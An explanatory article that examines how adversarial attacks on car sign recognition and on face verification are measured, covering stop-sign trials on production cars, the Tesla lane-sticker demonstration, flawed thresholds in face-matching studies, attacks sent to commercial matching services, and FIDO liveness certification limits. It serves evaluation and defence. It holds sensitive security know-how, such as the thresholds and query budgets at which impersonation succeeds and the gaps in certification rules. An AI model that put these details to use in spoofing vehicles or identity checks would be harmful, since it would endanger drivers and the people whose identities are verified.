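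Sign memory can't fully explain the results on the four cars, because the only car without it resisted all six altered stop signs, while the vulnerable car had it. A single car without memory is weak evidence about memory in general, but the results suggest that differences between the cars' detectors mattered at least as much.

### Two formulas for a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas that estimate success over a whole approach from frame-by-frame results:

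hiding success = product over all ranges of *f*ᵢ^(*d* ÷ (*nvt*))

appearing success = 1 − product over all ranges of (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*d* ÷ (*nvt*))

The tester divides the approach into *n* ranges of equal length, and *f*ᵢ is the share of frames in range *i* in which the attack works. The model normally detects the sign from a distance *d*, the car travels at speed *v*, and it needs at least a time *t* to store a sign. The car travels *vt* in that time, so the approach contains *m* = *d* ÷ (*vt*) segments, and the car has one chance to store the sign in each segment.

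If the attack has the same success rate *p* everywhere, the formulas reduce to *p*^*m* for hiding and 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m* for appearing. The second expression is the formula for at least one success in several attempts. With a 50% rate in each of five segments:

hiding success = 0.5^5 = 3.1%

appearing success = 1 − 0.5^5 = 96.9%

A frame-by-frame average would be 50% for both. Five segments is realistic because a sign is typically in view for at least two to five seconds at normal speeds, and the three cars could store a sign within a second.

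Wang and colleagues then re-scored their outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, using the research models on which the attacks had been prepared.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Weakest five-metre range | Re-scored for a whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack hid the sign in almost every frame from beyond 20 metres, but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would usually detect and store it. The SIB attack is not that weak at any distance, so it keeps about half its original success rate.

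Re-scoring can also reverse a comparison between attacks or shrink an apparent improvement. The hiding version of SIB has a higher frame average than the appearing version, at 87.1% against 29.1%, but over a whole approach the appearing version does better, at 87.6% against 45.1%. A refinement to RP2's appearing attack raised its frame average from 67.6% to 82.8%, but its re-scored rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

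### How speed and storage time change the answer

The re-scored figures are averages over three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph) and over storage times from 0.05 to 1 second. The tests on the cars showed only that one second was enough, so the true storage time could be anywhere in that range or shorter. For SIB at 30 mph, the hiding formula gives about 70% if storing a sign takes one second, 50% if it takes half a second, and 0.1% if it takes 0.05 seconds, which is a single frame. The published 45.1% combines results across these storage times, though any given car has only one.

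Speed has a similar effect, and the car trials took place at only 5 mph. Suppose the car normally detects a sign from 30 metres, needs one second to store it, and faces an attack with a 90% chance of working in each segment. At 30 mph, the approach contains about 2.2 segments and the formula gives a success rate of 79%. At 5 mph, it contains about 13.4 segments and the rate falls to 24%. The slow trials gave the cars far more opportunities to detect the sign than driving at normal road speed would. If the formula is even roughly right, 6.67% could be an underestimate of how often the same signs would succeed at road speed. The two successful combinations are also more worrying because they defeated the car under conditions that favoured it.

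### Are the segments independent?

The formulas multiply the segment rates, which is correct only if success in one segment is independent of success in the next. Independence is as doubtful for segments as for video frames, because every segment of an approach has the same print, camera and weather.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that on some share of approaches the attack either works in all five segments or fails in all five, and that on the remaining approaches the segments are independent. That share is then equal to the correlation between any two segments. With a success rate of 50% in each segment:

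| Correlation between segments | Hiding success | Appearing success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the published formulas) | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 26.6% | 73.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 quadruples the hiding rate. At full correlation, sign memory makes no difference and the frame average is correct. The formulas therefore probably understate the hiding rate and overstate the appearing rate, though nobody has measured by how much.

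Even if results are correlated across segments, however, an attack can't succeed in all of them more often than it succeeds in its weakest segment. If a car can store a sign while it travels five metres, which takes 0.37 seconds at 30 mph, RP2 can hide the sign on at most 10.0% of approaches and FTE on at most 3.1%. The re-scored figure for FTE, 5.2%, is higher because it includes longer storage times, for which the formula averages the weakest segment with its neighbours. The main conclusion about RP2 and FTE therefore doesn't depend on assuming independence, but the estimate for SIB does, because its limit is 56.6%.

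Another assumption is that an attack's success rate per frame equals its chance of success over a whole segment. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, independently, and a one-second segment has 20 frames. If the car stores the sign after a single detection, the attack prevents this only 12% of the time. If the car needs 20 detections in a row, the attack almost always succeeds. The actual success rate over a segment depends on the manufacturer's design, which outsiders don't know.

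The car trials offer a rough check on the formulas. Wang and colleagues tested the hiding attacks on six research models that they hadn't used to prepare the attacks. The average success rate was 39.1% over frames and 12.6% after re-scoring. The interval from the car trials, 1% to 22%, includes the re-scored average but not the frame average. This is decent evidence that frame averages overstate the danger of hiding attacks. It is much weaker evidence for the formulas themselves, because many other methods could also produce figures within that interval, and the re-scoring assumed speeds five to seven times higher than those in the trials.

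The all-or-nothing results are harder to interpret. If every run had an independent 12.6% chance of success, about ten of the 30 combinations should have had mixed results, but none did. Something constant between runs, such as the printed pattern or the car's detector, evidently decided most outcomes. Such factors would also tend to make the segments within a run alike, which is evidence against independence. But the slow driving could have produced the same pattern even if the segments were independent. An attack with an 80% chance of working in each of 13.4 independent segments succeeds on only 5% of approaches, so all but the strongest attacks would almost always fail. A tester would have to repeat the runs at higher speeds to separate these explanations.

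### False signs on two production cars

If sign memory works as Wang and colleagues describe, it should be easier to make a production car detect a false sign than to hide a real one from it. Ma and colleagues tested their false-sign posters on two production cars in 2025 and reported a 97% success rate. The posters showed a 5 km/h speed limit and, for one of the cars, a "Children Crossing" sign. The researchers placed the posters straight ahead and to the side and drove past ten times in each set-up on a sunny afternoon, while someone in the back seat watched the car's displays for the false sign. After each run they moved the car away from the site until its memory had cleared, so that a stored detection could not count as another success.

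The difference from 6.67% is large and in the direction that sign memory would produce. But the two trials used different cars, signs and attacks, so memory is only one possible cause. Ma and colleagues' speed limit poster had already fooled a research model in nearly every frame on a sunny day, and an attack that strong would probably succeed even on a car with no sign memory. The digital control described earlier makes it unlikely that just any poster in the same style would have worked, but Ma and colleagues don't report driving the cars past a harmless one.

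They also argue that sign memory would raise the success rate of their false stop sign at night from 47.8% to 100% on a commercial system. The formula gives about 96% for five independent segments, but correlation between segments would lower that figure. They tested the cars only in daylight and only with other signs.

Both studies of production cars measured what appeared on a screen, where a false sign may show up too late to affect the driving. Ma and colleagues tested this separately in a simulator, running each attack ten times. Their own false stop sign made the simulated car stop every time, but SIB's never did, because the car detected it only at close range. Yet Wang and colleagues report a re-scored success rate of 87.6% for SIB's appearing attack, because the formula counts a detection in any segment, including the last one before the sign. For a stop sign, the formula would be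 more useful if it counted only segments that leave enough room to brake.

### Earlier demonstrations

Production cars had failed in public demonstrations several years earlier. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) reported drive-by tests in which altered signs fooled a real car's sign recognition. They worked for Harman, an automotive supplier, and relied mostly on transfer attacks. They knew of no earlier report of an attack on a production-grade system. The tests showed that attacks could transfer to a production car, but a demonstration on one car can't show how common the weakness is.

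Also in 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, published tests of Tesla's Autopilot. The Register (2019) reports that the lab had found the flaws in 2017 and 2018 and told Tesla about them before publishing. The researchers first tried to stop the car from recognising a real lane line. According to IFLScience's *Hackers Make Tesla Autopilot Swerve Into Oncoming Traffic Using Just Stickers*, the car recognised the line easily, and the researchers concluded that hiding a lane inconspicuously would be difficult. They then used small stickers to create a false lane, and the car steered into the opposite lane.

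This result resembles the later finding that hiding a sign is harder than inventing one, although those reports contain no evidence that a memory for signs or lanes was responsible. Unlike the tests of sign displays, the lab's test also measured the car's actual movement. However, the lab had unusual access. Its own summary, reproduced in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, describes work based on full administrator control of the car's Autopilot computer. An attacker doesn't need such control to place stickers on a road, but may need it beforehand to work out what will fool the car.

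Tesla called the attack on its cameras unrealistic, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground* notes, as Tesla did, that the driver remained responsible for stepping in. An alert driver reduces the risk, but the demonstration didn't measure how quickly drivers would notice and correct the error.

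News coverage sometimes described attacks on a model as attacks on a car. MIT Technology Review wrote that researchers had used stickers to trick "a self-driving car" into misreading a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. In that study, by Eykholt and colleagues, the stickers fooled a classifier that was separate from the car, and the car wasn't driving itself.

### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

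Several recent studies use commercial parts without testing a complete commercial system. *PaniCar* (2025) examined whether flashing emergency lights make parked vehicles harder to detect. It used footage from the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, a car from another manufacturer and five simpler driver-assistance products. In one pair of Tesla images, a research detector's confidence score for the vehicle fell from 0.98 with the lights off to 0.03 with them on. The detector wasn't Tesla's, so this result doesn't show that the Tesla would have missed the parked vehicle.

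Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views. On one commercial camera, their attack made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real-world driving test, half a second of attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. This goes further than a sign on a display, because the software made a driving decision. However, the evidence that the attack is feasible at up to 40 km/h comes only from the CARLA simulator, and the driving framework was not a manufacturer's finished system.

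Driver-assistance functions other than sign recognition have had less systematic testing on production cars. The UC Irvine Institute of Transportation Studies' *Understanding the Cybersecurity Risks of HATS Autonomy Stack in Commercial Settings* describes a one-year project intended to extend large-scale tests of published attacks to automatic lane centring and adaptive cruise control. These functions steer, brake and accelerate the car directly, so a tester could record its movement as well as its display.

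## Research tests of face matching

Most research on face matching tests a single component, whereas the trials on production cars tested a finished product. Researchers give altered photographs to a recognition network and look at the similarity scores. These tests have no camera, liveness check or limit on attempts.

Many of these studies come from privacy research and test changes that people could make to their own photographs before posting them, to stop face recognition systems from identifying the person shown. A high attack success rate is the intended result, and a fall in the rate means less protection for that person. The results also matter to operators of verification systems that have to catch dodging.

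### How studies score dodging and impersonation

A dodging study usually compares each altered photograph with its unaltered original, while an impersonation study compares it with a photograph of the target person. Both then check the similarity score against a threshold.

To imitate an attacker who can't inspect the target, researchers commonly prepare the attack on three of four networks and test it on the fourth. They repeat this with each network left out in turn and average the four success rates. Each score therefore measures how well the attack transfers to a network it wasn't prepared on, but only for networks of a familiar kind. Parlayıcı and colleagues point out that the four standard networks date from 2016 to 2019.

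An altered photograph can match the target and still match its owner. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that most images that succeeded at impersonation failed at dodging when the attacker had no access to the network. A study that reports only impersonation therefore provides little evidence about privacy.

### Most tests skip alignment

Parlayıcı and colleagues read the evaluation pipelines of thirteen methods published between 2021 and 2026 to check whether researchers align faces as deployed systems do. Only TIP-IM, from 2021, detected and aligned faces during scoring. Seven methods used the whole photograph, though one of these used photographs that were already aligned. Four cropped a box around the face without aligning it, and one didn't document its procedure. Three of the thirteen had no public evaluation script, so the evidence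 for those is weaker.

These differences make published rates hard to compare. Two papers evaluated the same method on the same dataset with the same nominal thresholds but reported success rates of 77.0% and 53.3% on the same network.

Parlayıcı and colleagues then scored the same altered files in two ways, first as whole photographs and then through a realistic pipeline that detects, aligns and crops the face. They set thresholds separately for each pipeline. The table shows dodging success, averaged over the four networks.

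| Attack | Whole photograph | Realistic pipeline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, a standard attack | 54.8% | 24.4% | −30.5 points |
| The researchers' own earlier attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | −6.9 points |
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% | +25.2 points |

(The TIP-IM figures come from 300 photographs and the others from 1,000. Rounding explains the small mismatches.)

MI-FGSM lost 56% of its apparent success, while the researchers' own attack lost 7%. TIP-IM did better in the realistic pipeline because its developers designed it for aligned faces. In a comparison of four attacks on the same number of photographs, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points under whole-image scoring but was within the range of the other three under realistic scoring. The usual test can therefore rank attacks wrongly as well as exaggerate their success.

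When Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of the realistic pipeline one at a time, resampling the face at a different scale lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 26.6 percentage points. Cropping lowered it by only 4.7, even though it removes part of the altered photograph. In another test, they kept the scale and crop fixed and moved the points at which the software samples the photograph by half a pixel of the resized image. MI-FGSM's success rate on one network fell from 66.0% to 10.5%. A rate this sensitive reflects the exact way the photograph is resized more than it reflects the network.

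The 56% loss fell to 36% when the researchers prepared the attack again with different settings for the substitute networks. On three newer networks that the researchers had not used to prepare any attack, MI-FGSM lost 90% to 98% of its success, and their own attack lost 20% to 69%. When they replaced their own pipeline with the detector, aligner and networks of a widely used software library, a version of MI-FGSM still lost between 37.7 and 54.7 points. The size of the error for this attack varies, but its direction is well established.

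There is independent evidence that preprocessing affects how often attacks succeed. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested three attacks with seven face detectors on 3,000 photographs of 300 people, using the same recognition network throughout. One attack succeeded every time when the attacker and the target system used the same detector, but 22% of the time with one mismatched pair. The resizing method made little difference.

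Croft and colleagues left alignment out of their tests. When Parlayıcı and colleagues changed the detector in a pipeline with alignment, MI-FGSM's success rate rose only from 24.4% to 25.2%. The two results are compatible because alignment puts the face in nearly the same position whichever detector finds it.

A more realistic test can produce a higher attack success rate. A deployed system usually holds a different photograph of the person from the one that was altered. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore compared altered photographs of 142 people with up to nine other photographs of the same person, and counted a success only if none matched. MI-FGSM succeeded about 65% of the time in this test, compared with 37% against the originals. This is partly because a system that checks several photographs needs a higher threshold to keep false accepts at 1%. Some of the successes may also be ordinary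 false rejects, in which even the unaltered photograph would have failed to match. These can't happen in the test against originals, where the unaltered photograph would be compared with itself.

### Thresholds copied since 2021

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each standard network. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced the thresholds to code from July 2021 and found the same values, to six decimal places, in the code of seven later methods. The original code labels them as thresholds for a 1% false accept rate (FAR), but none of the papers explains where they came from.

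A threshold is correct only for a particular pipeline, because the pipeline affects the similarity score between photographs of two strangers. Whole photographs often share backgrounds and framing, which raises the score between different people. To measure this effect, Parlayıcı and colleagues compared 500 unaltered photographs with one another.

| Network | Copied threshold | Correct for aligned faces | Correct for whole photographs | Actual FAR of copied threshold on whole photographs |
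|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 5.36% |

On aligned faces, the copied thresholds gave false accept rates of 0.79% to 2.04%, reasonably close to the nominal 1%. The 500 photographs had no names, so a few pairs might have shown the same person. The researchers repeated the test with 500 people known to be different. The copied thresholds admitted 1.5% to 8.9% of impostors on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned faces.

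The invented scores below show how much a threshold that is too low can distort the two success rates. Suppose the correct threshold is 0.40, but the researchers copy a threshold of 0.30.

| Task | Similarity scores | Successes at 0.30 | Successes at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging (succeeds below the threshold) | 0.15, 0.25, 0.34, 0.38, 0.55 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Impersonation (succeeds above the threshold) | 0.12, 0.22, 0.33, 0.37, 0.46 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

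The copied threshold understates the success rate of dodging, giving 40% instead of the correct 80%, and overstates that of impersonation, giving 60% instead of 20%. Both columns use the same network and photographs.

Parlayıcı and colleagues found errors of this kind in their own runs of two published impersonation methods. On whole photographs, using correct thresholds reduced AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. DiffAM's developers had reported 75.79%, and Parlayıcı's team could explain only a small part of the gap between that figure and their own, so these results do not correct the published figures. The researchers also found that changing one documented setting raised DiffAM's success rate on a single network from 49% to 81%.

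The thresholds also change how much alignment seems to matter. With the copied thresholds, AMT-GAN did 12.8 points worse in the realistic pipeline than on whole photographs. With correct thresholds, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily have been chance, and DiffAM did 8.1 points better in the realistic pipeline. The evidence that skipping alignment inflates success rates therefore applies to dodging, while the inflation for these two impersonation methods came from the thresholds.

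Even a threshold correctly set at a 1% false match rate is looser than many products would use. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tightened the required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Success rates measured at 1% may therefore poorly predict how often dodging or impersonation would succeed against a product with a stricter threshold.

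### Why a difference between success rates can mislead

The size of a drop in success rate, such as the 30.5 points for MI-FGSM, depends heavily on the starting rate. A success rate changes only when a photograph crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a new pipeline raises every similarity score by 0.03. A photograph that scored 0.28 now fails to dodge, but one that scored 0.10 still succeeds and one that scored 0.50 still fails. The drop therefore shows how many photographs were just below the threshold, not how far their scores moved.

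The difference shrinks when the initial success rate is near 0% or 100%, an effect known as saturation. If few photographs succeed at first, the rate cannot fall far, and if nearly all succeed by a wide margin, most will still succeed after their scores rise.

Parlayıcı and colleagues showed this by varying how much MI-FGSM could change each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The last column gives the paired similarity shift, an alternative measure.

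| Permitted change | Success on whole photographs | Drop in realistic pipeline | Paired similarity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 points | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | 11.0 points | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 points | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | 20.1 points | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | 10.7 points | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 points | −0.028 |

The largest drop in the success rate is 8.2 times the smallest, but the largest similarity shift is only 1.34 times the smallest. Most of the variation in the drop comes from saturation.

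The paired similarity shift compares the same altered photograph in both pipelines:

paired similarity shift = cos(whole) − cos(aligned)

Each cosine measures the similarity between the altered photograph and its original, both processed through the same pipeline. If the similarity is 0.20 for whole photographs and 0.31 after alignment, the shift is −0.11. A negative shift means the person is easier to recognise in the realistic pipeline, so the whole-image test overstated the protection.

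No threshold appears in this formula, and the derivation shows why. Let τ be the threshold for a pipeline. The margin by which a photograph dodges is τ − cos, and moving from whole photographs to aligned faces changes it by:

(τ(aligned) − τ(whole)) − (cos(aligned) − cos(whole))

An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself in both pipelines, so its margin changes only by the difference between the thresholds. Subtracting that difference leaves a shift of cos(whole) − cos(aligned), which does not depend on the researchers' choice of thresholds.

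The paired shift in similarity is most useful when a success rate has fallen almost to zero. On the three newer networks, MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 40.9% to 1.9%, a drop of 38.9 points, which is not much larger than the 30.5-point drop on the standard networks. But the paired shift was more than twice as large on the newer networks, at −0.239 compared with −0.109.

An evaluator can't estimate how many people a system would fail to recognise from the shift without also knowing the threshold and how the scores of the system's users are distributed. The same shift can also mean different things on different networks. Scores for pairs of strangers have a standard deviation of about 0.07 on IR152 and 0.16 on FaceNet, so a shift of 0.1 is large compared with the usual variation on IR152 and modest on FaceNet.

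Averages can also hide disagreement between networks. For the researchers' own attack, the average shift on the four standard networks was only −0.013 because a shift of +0.136 on MobileFace offset shifts of between −0.030 and −0.099 on the other three. The researchers could only partly explain the MobileFace result.

### Masks at two thresholds

The choice of threshold can also determine whether a matcher accepts a physical artefact. In *Custom silicone Face Masks*, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2019) photographed masks of eight people with three phones and submitted the images to two commercial face recognition products. The masks cost about $4,000 each. The table shows how often the products matched a mask to the person it represented, at a threshold that the manufacturers associated with a FAR of 0.1%.

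| Product | iPhone X | Samsung S7 | Samsung S8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLook | 10.12% | 12.21% | 28.20% |
| FaceVACS | 19.02% | 3.31% | 20.51% |

The often-quoted 28.2% is the worst of the six results. The phone also affects which product looks safer, because FaceVACS accepted more masks than VeriLook on the iPhone but fewer on the Samsung phones.

At the stricter threshold, set for a FAR of 0.01%, neither product accepted any mask on any phone. Neither product rejected a genuine user at either threshold. The samples are too small to establish that the stricter threshold stops the attack without rejecting more genuine users. With the eight masks as the independent trials, zero acceptances are compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 31%. Each phone provided at most 100 genuine comparisons, so a false reject rate of 3% could have gone unnoticed.

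Ramachandra and colleagues also used the manufacturers' thresholds without adjusting them for their own photographs. They had at most 756 ordinary impostor comparisons per phone, far too few to confirm a FAR of 0.01%. The masks were on stands, and the researchers said future tests should include people wearing them. The acceptance rates are for matching without a liveness check, so they are not rates for a complete product.

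A high threshold doesn't stop every artefact. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) cites an acceptance rate of about 99% for faces printed on T-shirts, using two recognition systems at their chosen thresholds. It also notes that earlier studies of printed photographs and screens chose their thresholds in different ways. Those studies suggest that systems better at recognising genuine users may be more vulnerable to such attacks. That makes sense for a matcher without a liveness check, because a good picture of someone looks like that person.

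### Tests through commercial matching services

Some researchers send photographs to a commercial online matching service. The service uses a detector, preprocessing and recognition network that the researchers did not build and cannot inspect, so this is a stronger test of transfer than leaving out one of four familiar networks.

Parlayıcı and colleagues submitted about 100 altered photographs from each attack to Face++ and Amazon Rekognition. The table compares the dodging rates on these services with the laboratory rates for the same photographs on IR152.

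| Attack | Laboratory, whole photograph | Laboratory, realistic pipeline | Face++ | Rekognition at threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| The researchers' own earlier attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |

The realistic pipeline predicted all four commercial results better than whole-image scoring did, but it was still far off for the researchers' own attack on Rekognition. The services use different networks as well as different preprocessing, so the table can't show how much of each gap comes from alignment.

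Setting a fair threshold was difficult on both services. Face++ documents one threshold as giving a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 0.1%, but at that threshold it accepted 1.7% of 300 ordinary impostor pairs. On Rekognition, none of the 300 pairs scored above 10 out of 100, so any threshold from 10 to 90 was consistent with a FAR of 1% or less. Over that range, the success rate of the researchers' own attack rose from 7% to 32%, so the test did not give a single success rate at a 1% FAR.

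Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting an average score. *Flux-Guard* (2026), another study of photograph protection, gives average confidence scores for impersonation from the services Face++ and Aliyun. An average can't show how many attacks would succeed. If every image scores 70, none passes a threshold of 80, but if half score 95 and half score 45, the average is the same and half pass. Fitzsimmons and Czajka did better in their interference study by reporting errors on clean and attacked images at false match rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, for every model where this was possible.

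Customers of these services choose their own thresholds. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sets a default of 80 for the Rekognition function that compares two faces, according to its *CompareFaces* documentation. Elsewhere, AWS recommends 99 where highly accurate matches are important. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) tested impersonation at thresholds of 80, 90 and 99, using an earlier attack and a new one.

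| Rekognition threshold | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 21.13% | 99.90% |
| 90 | 9.27% | 99.83% |
| 99 | 0.33% | 92.80% |

An evaluator who had only the earlier attack would have concluded that a threshold of 99 almost eliminates the risk. The 0.33% success rate was accurate for that attack but a very poor estimate of the worst case. Rates for commercial services can also go out of date. The earlier attack's developers had reported 27.0% at a threshold of 80. Kim and colleagues got a lower figure, which they think may reflect a newer version of the service.

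The 92.8% figure depends on the attacker being able to make up to 100 queries about each person, see a similarity score each time, and send images straight to the service. A finished product might return only a yes or no and lock after a few failures. At a threshold of 99, the success rate stayed low until the attacker had made about 50 queries, so a strict limit on attempts could greatly reduce it.

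The matching function doesn't include these protections. AWS says it compares two still images and returns a similarity score without storing the result. It therefore can't detect whether a live person was in front of a camera, and customers who want to lock users out after repeated failures have to set that up separately. AWS also recommends human review for decisions that affect someone's rights or access to services. Reviewers might have stopped many of the impersonations, because Kim and colleagues report that the accepted faces didn't look like the targets to a person.

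This test is most relevant to injection attacks on a complete product. Kim and colleagues suggest that the attack might also work through a camera if combined with a presentation attack, but they didn't test that.

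## Laboratory certification of face verification

A certification test includes the camera and the liveness check, which research tests of face matching usually leave out. Staff at an accredited laboratory hold photographs, screens and masks up to a product's camera and record whether the product accepts them as the person they show. Unlike the carmakers in the trials on production cars, the vendor asks for the test, supplies the product and wants to pass.

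The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for signing in to online services, publishes the rules for one such scheme in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The rules cover two programmes. One certifies the biometric components of devices such as phones. The other certifies products for remote identity verification, which compare a customer's selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Most of what follows concerns the second programme.

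### How a laboratory attacks a product

The vendor sets the operating threshold before the test, and nobody may change it until the test ends. The laboratory uses this threshold to measure the rates of successful attacks, false accepts and false rejects. Without this rule, a vendor could choose a strict threshold for the attacks and a lenient one for genuine users, and report two good results that the product could not achieve with a single threshold.

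The laboratory counts transactions. A transaction may include several attempts to capture a face, should last no more than 30 seconds, and ends when the product accepts or rejects the person.

For the attack tests, the laboratory recruits 15 people, enrols them, and makes artefacts that imitate them. The FIDO Alliance grades artefacts by the time, skill and equipment an attacker would need, and by how hard it would be to get suitable images of the victim.

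| Level | Attacker's effort | Source of the face | Examples | Types the laboratory must test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day, no special skill | Photo from social media | Printed or displayed photo | 6 |
| B | Up to a week, some skill | Video or high-quality photo | Displayed video, paper mask | 8 |
| C | More than a week, expert skill | High-quality photo or 3D data | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face | 0 |

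The $4,000 silicone masks that Ramachandra and colleagues tried on two commercial matchers would be Level C, so a product can pass without being tested against one. The types can also be quite similar. Photographs from two printer models count as two types, so 14 types may represent far fewer than 14 distinct methods of attack.

The laboratory makes one artefact of each type for each person, 210 in total, and presents each artefact in 10 transactions. The test therefore has 2,100 transactions, with 150 using each type and 140 targeting each person.

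Four of the eight Level B types must suit the product's particular technology, which makes the test slightly adaptive. But the laboratory must also give the vendor its recipes and materials well before testing, and the vendor can then prepare for these exact artefacts. Real attackers give no such notice, so the results are better evidence about familiar attacks than about new ones.

### What the rates count

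The main measure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which the laboratory calculates separately for each type of artefact:

IAPAR = (attack transactions that the full system accepts) ÷ (attack transactions conducted)

An attack succeeds only if the artefact gets past the liveness check and matches the victim's face. If the liveness check misses 10% of the masks and the matcher accepts 60% of those, the IAPAR is 6%. A product whose liveness check misses 60% and whose matcher accepts 10% of those has the same IAPAR, but that result depends much more on the masks being poor likenesses.

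If a product can't capture a usable face from an artefact, the attempt counts as a transaction but not as a success for the attacker, which is reasonable because the attacker doesn't get in. If a product doesn't respond at all to a certain material, the laboratory may stop after three artefacts and record an IAPAR of 0% for it. A zero for one type can therefore come from three artefacts instead of 15.

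The false accept rate (FAR) can't replace the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), because the laboratory measures the FAR by comparing each person's ordinary selfies with other people's documents. The FIDO Alliance notes that the FAR "does not provide any information" on how a product would behave under a dedicated attack.

The corresponding measure for genuine users is the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

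BPCER = (genuine presentations wrongly flagged as attacks) ÷ (genuine presentations)

BPCER covers only the liveness check. The false reject rate (FRR) covers the whole transaction, so it also includes genuine users whose faces don't match their documents.

A product could achieve an IAPAR of zero by rejecting everyone. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for these tests, therefore added a relative measure called RIAPAR. ID R&D, a company that sells liveness software, explains it as a simple sum:

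RIAPAR = IAPAR + FRR

A product that rejects everyone has an IAPAR of 0% and an FRR of 100%, so its RIAPAR, the sum of the two, is 100%. RIAPAR therefore exposes products that block attacks by rejecting genuine users too, but it isn't a probability, because the two rates have different denominators. It also weights both errors equally. A product that accepts 6% of attacks and rejects 1% of genuine users scores 7%, and so does one that accepts 1% of attacks and rejects 6% of genuine users. A bank would probably prefer the second because it accepts fewer attacks, and a cinema would probably prefer the first because it rejects fewer genuine users.

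### Why there is a limit for each type

To pass, a product may accept at most 7% of the transactions for each type of artefact and at most 4% of all attack transactions. In a test of the standard size, these limits are 10 out of 150 transactions for each type and 84 out of 2,100 overall.

The limit for each type of attack catches serious weaknesses that the overall limit can miss. Suppose a product accepts half of all transactions with one type of paper mask and rejects all other attacks. It has accepted 75 of 2,100 transactions, or 3.6%, which is within the overall limit. But an attacker who discovers the weakness will use only that mask and succeed in half of their attempts.

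ISO/IEC gives a similar example with two systems and ten types of artefact. One system detects every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The other system detects 85% of every type. The first system has the better average but is worse against an attacker who knows about the tenth type. If something else prevents attackers from using that type, the first is better.

A product can pass both limits and still be very weak for particular people if the successful attacks cluster on them. Ten acceptances out of 150 could mean that every artefact works occasionally, or that one person's artefact works every time and the other 14 never do. At the extreme, eight types could each have one artefact that always works, with each of the eight imitating a different person. The product would have accepted 80 of 2,100 transactions and passed both limits, although an attacker with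 all 14 types of artefact could impersonate eight of the 15 people at will. Real results are unlikely to follow this pattern exactly, but the two percentages can't rule it out.

The FIDO Alliance also allows for chance when it assesses ordinary errors, but not when it assesses attacks. A product passes on FAR and FRR only if the upper end of an 80% confidence interval is below the limit, whereas for IAPAR only the measured rate has to meet the limit. Applying the 80% rule to attacks would lower the maximum for one type from 10 acceptances to about 7, even if every transaction were independent. Under the current rule, a product whose true acceptance rate for one type of attack is 10% has about an 11% chance of passing on that type.

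The FIDO Alliance argues that vendors will aim well below the limit to avoid failing by bad luck. That's plausible for vendors who can measure their own IAPAR accurately, but the test doesn't check whether vendors aim that low.

### A certificate that reports 0.00%

The FIDO Alliance (2024) certified iProov Dynamic Liveness in July 2024, after tests by the laboratory Ingenium Biometrics. The certificate gives a FAR of 0.021%, an FRR of 0.14% and an IAPAR of 0.00%. The certification is for "Level 1", which is unrelated to Level A artefacts. Level 2 requires a lower FAR and more people in the tests of ordinary errors, but its attack tests and limits are the same as Level 1's.

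The certificate doesn't give the number of attack transactions, and the FIDO Alliance issued it under the previous version of the rules. If the test had the standard size of 2,100 transactions, 0.00% means that no attack succeeded, since a single success would have appeared as 0.05%. How much this good result proves about future attacks of the same types depends on what counts as an independent trial, as explained earlier with the rule of three.

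| What counts as one trial | Trials | 95% upper limit after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| A person, for one type of artefact | 15 | 18.1% |
| A transaction, for one type | 150 | 2.0% |
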